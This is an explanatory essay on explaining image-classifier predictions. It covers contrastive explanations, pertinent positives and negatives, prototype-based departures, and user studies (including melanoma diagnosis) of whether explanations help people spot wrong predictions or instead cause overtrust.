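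Erasing features is a good way to show what supports the prediction for one picture. "Harbour" and "forest" are surroundings, so these results suggest the classifier may recognise some ships and deer by where they are, much as the wolf classifier used snow. To know what the classifier would predict for other pictures, a user needs the stronger kind of sufficiency, because those pictures can contain features that this one lacks.

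Erasing a feature can also change the strength of others, because the directions for related features overlap. To avoid testing every combination, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased feature never switches the classifier from its original answer to another. They report evidence that this holds for their networks.

They also look for the smallest sets of features whose removal changes the prediction. For picture A, the royal beak is such a set, because without it "royal" drops to 35, below "emperor" at 47.

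### Why a cat and not a dog?

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in the social sciences, gives such questions the form "Why P rather than Q?". P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which didn't happen and often goes unstated.

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a cause that made the difference between the two. In his example, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones didn't have syphilis. Steroids can explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, but not why Johnson beat another runner who also took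 them.

Lipton rejects a weaker condition proposed by the philosopher David Lewis, which requires a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis, so it meets Lewis's condition even if Jones also had syphilis. But if both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why only he got paresis.

By Lipton's condition, slit pupils can explain why an animal is a cat rather than a dog, but fur, whiskers and claws can't. Explaining why it is a cat rather than a fox takes another difference, such as a short muzzle. No single list of features works for every alternative, so a system has to know or guess which one the user has in mind. The class with the second-highest probability is a reasonable guess.

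Lipton's condition is about causes, and an animal's features don't cause it to be a cat. The 2017 survey makes the same point about beetles, which must have six legs but aren't beetles because of their legs. But features can cause a classifier to output "cat". To explain the prediction, a feature must therefore both differ between the classes and affect their scores, so slit pupils don't explain the output of a classifier that ignores eyes.

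Usually there are several differences, some of them pointing in opposite directions, and Lipton leaves open how an explanation should handle them. For a classifier that adds up weighted scores, we can calculate how much each one contributed. In penguin picture A, "royal" leads by 68:

| Prototype | Contribution to the lead of "royal" over "emperor" |
|---|---|
| Royal's beak | +80 |
| Royal's yellow crest | +30 |
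| Black back and white belly | −2 |
| Emperor's beak | −10 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | −30 |

The logarithms of likelihood ratios serve the same purpose in naive Bayes. A user who reads only the first two rows gets a true answer to "Why royal rather than emperor?", but doesn't learn that the neck patch was strong evidence for emperor. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which translates Lipton's condition into formal logic, also finds that citing a difference between the fact and the foil may not be enough, and adds requirements about what the two have in common.

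### Features whose absence matters

A doctor may diagnose flu because a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. The symptoms that are present would also fit pneumonia, and the absence of the other two rules it out. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, developed a way to produce explanations like this for neural networks. They borrow two terms from medicine:

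- A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features in the input that would be enough, by themselves, to get the same prediction.
- A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features missing from the input that would change the prediction if they were there.

For a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of pixels that looks like a thin 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the 3 into a 5. To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for an addition δ to the picture x that minimises:

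c × max(score of the original class − highest other score, −κ) + size of δ + γ × (reconstruction error of x + δ)

The method computes both scores for the altered picture. The first term is positive as long as the original class leads, so reducing it pushes the search towards additions that make another class win. The number κ sets the margin by which the other class should win. The second term keeps the addition small, and c and γ weight the first and last terms.

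The last term keeps the altered picture realistic. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds ordinary digits well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests that the altered picture no longer looks like a digit. For pertinent positives, the method uses a similar formula but searches for a part of the original picture that still gets the original class as the prediction when everything else is blank.

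The shortest explanation wasn't always the clearest. Without the autoencoder, a small piece of a 2's tail was enough for the network to classify the image as a 2. With the autoencoder, the pertinent positive contained more pixels and was easier to recognise as a 2.

A pertinent positive is sufficient only in the easier sense, since the test removes the rest of the picture and adds nothing. Adding the horizontal line leaves every pixel of the original 3 in place but changes the prediction to 5. So however many of the features present in the 3 a list includes, it can be sufficient in the stronger sense only if it also includes something absent. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the input would have to change for the prediction to change.

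Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the method on a company's invoices, which a network had rated as low, medium or high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent positives were that the vendor was registered with the company and that the goods were of a risky type. The pertinent negative was that the vendor wasn't on any list of forbidden parties. An expert agreed that registration kept the risk manageable, and added that the company would have blocked the invoice if the vendor had been on such a list.

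Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. For the better of two older methods, which only cover features that are present, they accepted 88.2%, which is about one invoice fewer than for the pertinent positives. The result for pertinent negatives is more interesting because the older methods had no equivalent.

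Expert approval of an explanation doesn't show that the classifier is accurate. In another test, the network classified people as autistic or not from brain scans and was right only about 61% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. Its explanations still agreed with earlier findings about autism.

Pertinent negatives are most useful when the classes are similar. A microwave lacks many features that an airplane has, but listing them would not help explain why it was classified as a microwave.

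### Departures from the class

A missing feature can also be a sign that the object is unusual for its class, even if adding the feature wouldn't change the prediction. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method for identifying such departures in an existing network's predictions. For each prediction, PCX estimates how much each of the network's internal features contributed to the class score. It then groups the training pictures of a class that have similar contributions. The centre of each group is a prototype, which represents a typical way of reaching the prediction rather than a typical picture or part. A class can have several prototypes, for example for flamingos photographed from different distances.

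For a new picture, PCX subtracts the closest prototype from the picture's own list of contributions:

departure = contributions in this picture − contributions in the prototype

In one example, a network correctly recognises a flamingo. An ordinary list of shared features would include feathers, the colour red and water. PCX also shows how much each feature contributes compared with what is usual for the class. Feathers contribute about as much as usual, the surrounding water contributes more, and red contributes less, which shows that the bird is paler than the network's typical flamingo.

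PCX also calculates how likely such a list of contributions is for the class, which gives a single score for how unusual the prediction is. Dreyer and colleagues used this score with networks trained on the birds to separate bird photographs from unrelated pictures. The score ranked an unrelated picture as more unusual than a bird about 98% of the time, compared with 92% for a method based on softmax probabilities. So the departures contain information that the probability leaves out. On two other collections, a different method that doesn't provide explanations did slightly better than PCX.

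PCX compares how much features contribute to a prediction, not just how strongly they activate, and this helps it spot unusual predictions. In a harder test, with similar kinds of animal, contributions identified outliers with a score of 71–83%, depending on the network, compared with 54–61% for activations and 50% for guessing. A feature can be present in a picture without affecting the prediction, and including many such features makes unusual predictions harder to spot.

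A prediction can also be typical of its class but rely on irrelevant features. The prototype for "carton" in one network relied most on a faint Chinese watermark, and a separate group of carton predictions relied on cats, because the training data had many photographs of cats in boxes. Another network misclassified a blurred picture as a Windsor tie, and PCX didn't flag the prediction as unusual. Many of the training pictures of ties had low resolution, so blur was a typical reason for predicting "Windsor tie". Similarly, PCX probably wouldn't flag a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf if the classifier usually recognised wolves by snow. Developers have to inspect the prototypes themselves to catch errors like these.

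PCX can only report features that the network has and uses for the predicted class. The features have no names, so someone has to look at example pictures and decide that one means "red" and another "water". The risk of misreading them is the same as for other shown features.

### A better sentence about the cat

In the earlier naive Bayes example, with equally many cats and dogs, an animal with fur, whiskers, claws and slit pupils had a 0.93 probability of being a cat. Suppose it also has no tail, and that this is equally rare in cats and dogs, so that the probability stays the same. A better explanation would be:

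"This is a cat (0.93) rather than a dog because it has slit pupils. If its pupils had been round, the prediction would have been 'dog' (0.88). It also has fur, whiskers and claws, but so do most dogs. Unlike most cats, it has no tail."

Slit pupils are enough for the classifier to predict "cat", unlike the original list of fur, whiskers and claws. If the animal had slit pupils but no fur, whiskers or claws, the probability of "cat" would still be 0.63. The classifier would therefore mislabel a viper as a cat, because a viper has slit pupils but none of the other three features. The missing tail doesn't affect the probability, but the user can check why it is missing. The animal may be a Manx, or the photograph may have cut off its tail.

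## Do these explanations help people judge a prediction?

People can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. DARPA allowed for this when it planned its programme. A slide in Gunning's 2016 presentation to applicants listed measures of whether an explanation works, including these four:

| Effect on the user | DARPA's measure |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Users' ratings of how clear and useful it is |
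| Trusting the system | Whether users' later trust and use are appropriate |
| Predicting the system | Whether users can tell what it will do, and where it is strong or weak |
| Deciding better | Whether users perform their own task better |

A fifth, extra-credit measure was whether users could find and correct errors. The planners recognised that an explanation could also make users perform worse, and they included tests of existing methods for comparison. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues describe the programme's goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

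People seem to like explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants in the *HIVE* studies how accurate a system without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with them. On average, it had to be 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one, such as driving. But trusting a system only helps if people trust its right predictions more than its wrong ones. Trusting a wrong prediction enough to accept it is called overtrust, and rejecting a right one is called undertrust.

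### Naming the signs of melanoma

Skin cancer is a good test case because dermatologists already use named features to diagnose it. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies of dermatologists working with and without AI. AI raised their accuracy in all nine. There is much less evidence about explanations. Of 26 papers on explanations for skin cancer classifiers, only eight looked at how people interact with them.

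Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that classifies magnified pictures of skin as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or nevus, an ordinary mole. It names the features it finds, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and outlines them. To train it, fourteen dermatologists marked such features on 3,611 pictures. They knew the diagnosis for each picture, which may have made them more likely to see melanoma features in melanomas.

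The system predicts melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, so it is a concept bottleneck model with an unusually simple final step. But according to the paper's description of the study, its explanations included only features with a confidence above 0.7, or the single most likely one if none reached 0.7. A doctor could therefore see only one feature for a diagnosis that had required two.

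116 clinicians completed the study's three phases, which were at least two weeks apart. In the first phase, each clinician diagnosed 15 pictures, one of them a repeat, without the system's help. They diagnosed the same pictures with the system's diagnosis in the second phase, and with both its diagnosis and its explanation in the third. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles.

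| Support | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the system | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | | |
| Diagnosis | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and features | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding the features made no significant difference (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than before, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The system's balanced accuracy was 81%, so the clinicians would have done better on average by always accepting its diagnosis.

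Chanda and colleagues did find that clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses increased by an average of 12%, and their trust in the system's diagnoses by 18%. These percentages make the effects look larger than they were. On the ten-point scales, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8, and average trust from about 6.7 to just under 7. The percentages are probably larger because the researchers averaged percentage changes, which gives more weight to rises than to falls. If one score rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the average score is unchanged, but the average percentage change is +25%.

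Clinicians' trust also depended more on whether the system matched their own judgment than on how strong its evidence was. Trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the system and 4.8 when they disagreed. When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the system somewhat more if it listed features they had chosen themselves in the first phase. Trust was practically the same whether the system reported strong evidence (6.95) or weak evidence (6.96).

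For moles, agreement on the features did not increase trust. The system most often explained a mole as a "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma, because one dermatologist had chosen this label for most of the moles in the training data. Many clinicians disagreed with this explanation. The label also gives a doctor little to check, since it only restates the diagnosis and adds that the picture is misleading.

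### A small gain in the second study

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures each, first with only the system's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

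With eight melanomas and eight moles, each picture counts for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. If we count only how many dermatologists improved and how many got worse, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. This test is cruder than the paper's because it ignores the size of each change, but it suggests that the evidence isn't overwhelming.

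The larger problem is the order of the phases. Every dermatologist saw the explanations second, on the same pictures in the same order, after an average of three weeks. They may have improved because they had more practice or because they were more careful the second time. Chanda and colleagues cite studies of radiologists to argue that doctors remember medical images poorly. This makes it less likely that participants remembered individual pictures, but it doesn't rule out practice or a change in effort. A control group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have helped separate these effects.

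In the 2024 study, which used the same order, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points from the second phase to the third. This is some evidence against a large practice effect. But participants in that study also had to rate their confidence and trust for every picture, which may have distracted them. Chanda and colleagues suggest this as one reason the two results differ. They also point out that the newer system was more accurate, at 86.5%, and showed only its most confident explanation. They write that the older system showed all the features it predicted, including doubtful ones, which doesn't match the 2024 paper's description of the display.

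Of the 76 dermatologists, 51 took part online and 25 in person. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% online and from 84.0% to 86.3% in person. The in-person gain was not statistically significant, but a group of 25 is too small to detect a gain of this size reliably.

The two systems also calculate the diagnosis differently. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that they could use training pictures without marked features. Both outputs depend on the same internal numbers, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the listed features.

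The study that found no gain in accuracy used explanations taken from the actual steps of the calculation, while the study that found a gain used explanations from a parallel output. The studies differ in too many ways to conclude that faithfulness makes explanations less useful. But better decisions aren't evidence of faithfulness, since a real feature can help a dermatologist whether or not the system used it.

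### More agreement or better judgement?

Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at spotting errors. When there are two classes, a user who rejects a prediction chooses the other class, so:

user's accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

Here r is the share of the system's predictions that are right, a is the share of right predictions the user accepts, and b is the share of wrong predictions the user accepts. The difference a − b measures how well the user tells right predictions from wrong ones. It is 0 for a user who accepts every prediction or accepts them at random.

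In this invented example, the system is right in 85 of 100 cases:

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | User's accuracy | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 60% | 74% | 6 of 15 |
| With explanations | 90% | 80% | 79.5% | 3 of 15 |

The explanations raise users' accuracy by 5.5 points, but users catch only half as many of the system's errors as they do without explanations. Their accuracy rises because they follow the system more often, and it is usually right.

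Something similar may have happened in the melanoma studies. In the 2024 study, clinicians agreed with the system significantly more often after they saw explanations. If the system was right on 81% of the pictures, the figures imply that clinicians accepted about 80% of its right predictions before the explanations and 82% after, while acceptance of wrong ones rose from 63% to 68%. On this rough estimate, the gap between the two rates fell from 17 points to 14. The increase for wrong predictions was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11, so the explanations may have caused considerable overtrust or none.

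In a 2025 study, dermatologists agreed with the system in 85.5% of the cases with eye-tracking data before the explanations and 87.4% after. Because the system was more accurate than the dermatologists, greater agreement could account for part of their improvement. They looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system, both before and after the explanations, which suggests that they didn't just ignore a diagnosis that conflicted with their own.

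### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues separately measured how often people accepted right and wrong predictions. They showed participants a bird photograph and the explanation for a classifier's prediction, and asked whether the prediction seemed correct. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. The table includes BagNet and Grad-CAM, which highlight the parts of a picture that count towards the class.

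| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's matching parts helped them somewhat to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but ProtoTree's hardly helped. Confusion about decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's result, since participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly.

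Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. No group judged predictions without the explanations, so the study doesn't show that the explanations made people more trusting. Participants may have assumed from the start that the classifier was usually right.

A second task reduced this bias by showing four possible classes for the same photograph, each with its own explanation. Participants had to choose the correct class, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. When the classifier's own prediction was correct, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM. When it was wrong, their success rate with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about the level of guessing, so the explanations were of little use when participants most needed them. Kim and colleagues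 didn't test the two prototype models on wrong predictions in this task.

The researchers simplified both prototype models' explanations after pilot studies in which people found them overwhelming. For ProtoTree, participants judged only the last two steps. The full explanations might be more useful to an expert, but they would take longer to check.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied people who made their own choice before seeing a different suggestion from an AI. In one group, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% switched when the AI was wrong and they were right. The explanations changed people's minds but barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. Participants with experience of AI did better with text explanations. They switched to 51.1% of the right suggestions and 36.9% of the wrong ones, so they avoided more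 errors but also rejected about half of the good advice. These figures are descriptive and were not included in the paper's statistical model.

### Predicting what the system will do

A user who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output, including its mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students. The classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, students studied examples with explanations and then predicted the output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for a changed version of the input. Half of the outputs were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by always giving the true answer.

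One of the explanations showed the most similar stored example and the features that mattered most for the match. It raised the accuracy of users' predictions about changed inputs by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 63%, but did not help with new inputs. This makes sense because knowing which features support a match helps a user predict what happens when one of them changes, but is less useful for an input with different features.

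The other significant improvement came from LIME, which lists features with positive or negative weights for a single prediction. It raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. A combination of four kinds of explanation got some of the highest ratings, but did not clearly improve predictions. Asking users whether they find an explanation helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them.

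People guess a model's prediction very well when the explanation almost reveals it. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi and colleagues showed people a picture with its ten best-matching prototypes, the strength of each match and a number for each prototype's class, then asked them to guess which class the model had predicted. People were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 93% for TesNet, but only 49% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes.

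The test included only pictures for which the model reached the same prediction with just the ten prototypes. Only 12% of ProtoPool's bird predictions met this condition, and only 39% would have with 100 prototypes. For ProtoPNet, participants could often succeed by picking the class number with the most and strongest matches, without looking at the birds. In a separate test, people found only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches similar. They could follow how the model added up its evidence while disagreeing with much of it.

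Newer studies still tend not to test whether people can spot errors. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to create prototypes for an existing classifier, so it doesn't need the classifier's training pictures. Participants asked which set of prototypes better fitted a picture chose the intended set 73% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for two other methods. They also ranked the three methods by how well each reflected the classifier's decision. Both results suggest that the prototypes are recognisable, but neither shows whether a user would notice a wrong prediction.

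*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a design that would also suit shared-feature explanations. Each participant sees only one of five conditions, which avoids the problem of order in the melanoma studies. Participants judge whether each of eight AI answers is right and earn 25 cents for every correct judgement. They then rate their trust in the system on a separate scale, so researchers can see whether a type of explanation raises trust without improving judgement.

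### Why a true list can support a wrong answer

A classifier often makes a mistake because the object resembles the wrong class. In the earlier invented example, 7% of dogs have slit pupils. If the classifier labels one of these dogs "cat (0.93)", it can correctly list slit pupils, fur, whiskers and claws. A careful user who checks will find all four and may become more confident in the wrong answer.

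We can calculate how much such a check should change the user's confidence in a prediction. Suppose all the listed features are present in 95% of the cases where the classifier is right and in 90% of the cases where it is wrong. Finding them all then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and should raise the probability that the prediction is right from 0.930 to only 0.933. Finding that at least one is missing has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5, and should lower the probability to 0.87. Most checks will therefore succeed and tell the user much less than a failed check would.

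The user may also count the same evidence twice. The classifier's 0.93 already reflects the slit pupils, so they shouldn't make the user more confident than that. They should change the user's confidence only if the user knows something about them that the 0.93 doesn't reflect, for example that this breed of dog often has such pupils.

The list also leaves out features that count against the predicted class, such as the dog's floppy ears. Chanda and colleagues describe a further risk with shown features in their 2024 paper. A dermatologist may find a relevant feature in a highlighted area and wrongly assume that the system used it.

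### Displays that might reduce overtrust

The most direct way to reduce overtrust is to show evidence against the prediction. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls this a counter-explanation, and cites earlier studies in which evidence for other answers reduced overtrust compared with ordinary supporting explanations. For the dog, the system could add "but it has floppy ears, which are more common in dogs". The paper proposes showing counter-explanations only when the user's trust is high, because people who already distrust the system may reject even more of its correct predictions.

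Another way to show people the alternatives is to put explanations for several classes side by side. *HIVE*'s second task suggests that people can make some use of this comparison, but the results with prototypes were far from reliable. Wording that expresses uncertainty seems to help even less. In the 2024 melanoma study, telling clinicians that the evidence was weak did not change their trust in the system and lowered their confidence in their own diagnoses only slightly, from 7.82 to 7.69.

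Users can also judge for themselves before they see the prediction, so that the list of features doesn't influence their first look. Allen and colleagues describe a study in a clinic where dermatologists made a decision first, then revised it after seeing the AI's result. With the AI's help, they detected melanomas more reliably and removed 19.2% fewer harmless moles. The study compared decisions before and after AI support, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from judging first.

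Another system in the same review, CheXplain, explains chest X-rays. Its designers found that doctors wanted probabilities as well as medical reasons, but tried to understand the AI's results only when relevant to a diagnosis they were already considering. This suggests letting doctors ask why the system didn't predict a particular alternative, such as pneumonia. A separate score for the quality of an explanation, like the one He and colleagues tested, may also help.

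Any display that makes users more sceptical can also cause undertrust, which matters more when the classifier is accurate. If 93% of predictions are right, rejecting an extra 1% of the right ones lowers the accuracy of the user's judgments about as much as rejecting an extra 13% of the wrong ones raises it. Suppose a counter-explanation reduces acceptance of wrong predictions from 80% to 60% and of right ones from 90% to 88%. The user catches twice as many errors, but the overall accuracy of their judgments falls by about half a percentage point.

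Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. A missed melanoma can be fatal, while removing a harmless mole usually leaves a small scar. A clinic could reasonably choose a display that lowers overall accuracy slightly if it helps doctors notice when the system has misclassified a melanoma as a mole. The same display would be a poor choice for an app that identifies birds, where one error is about as harmful as another.
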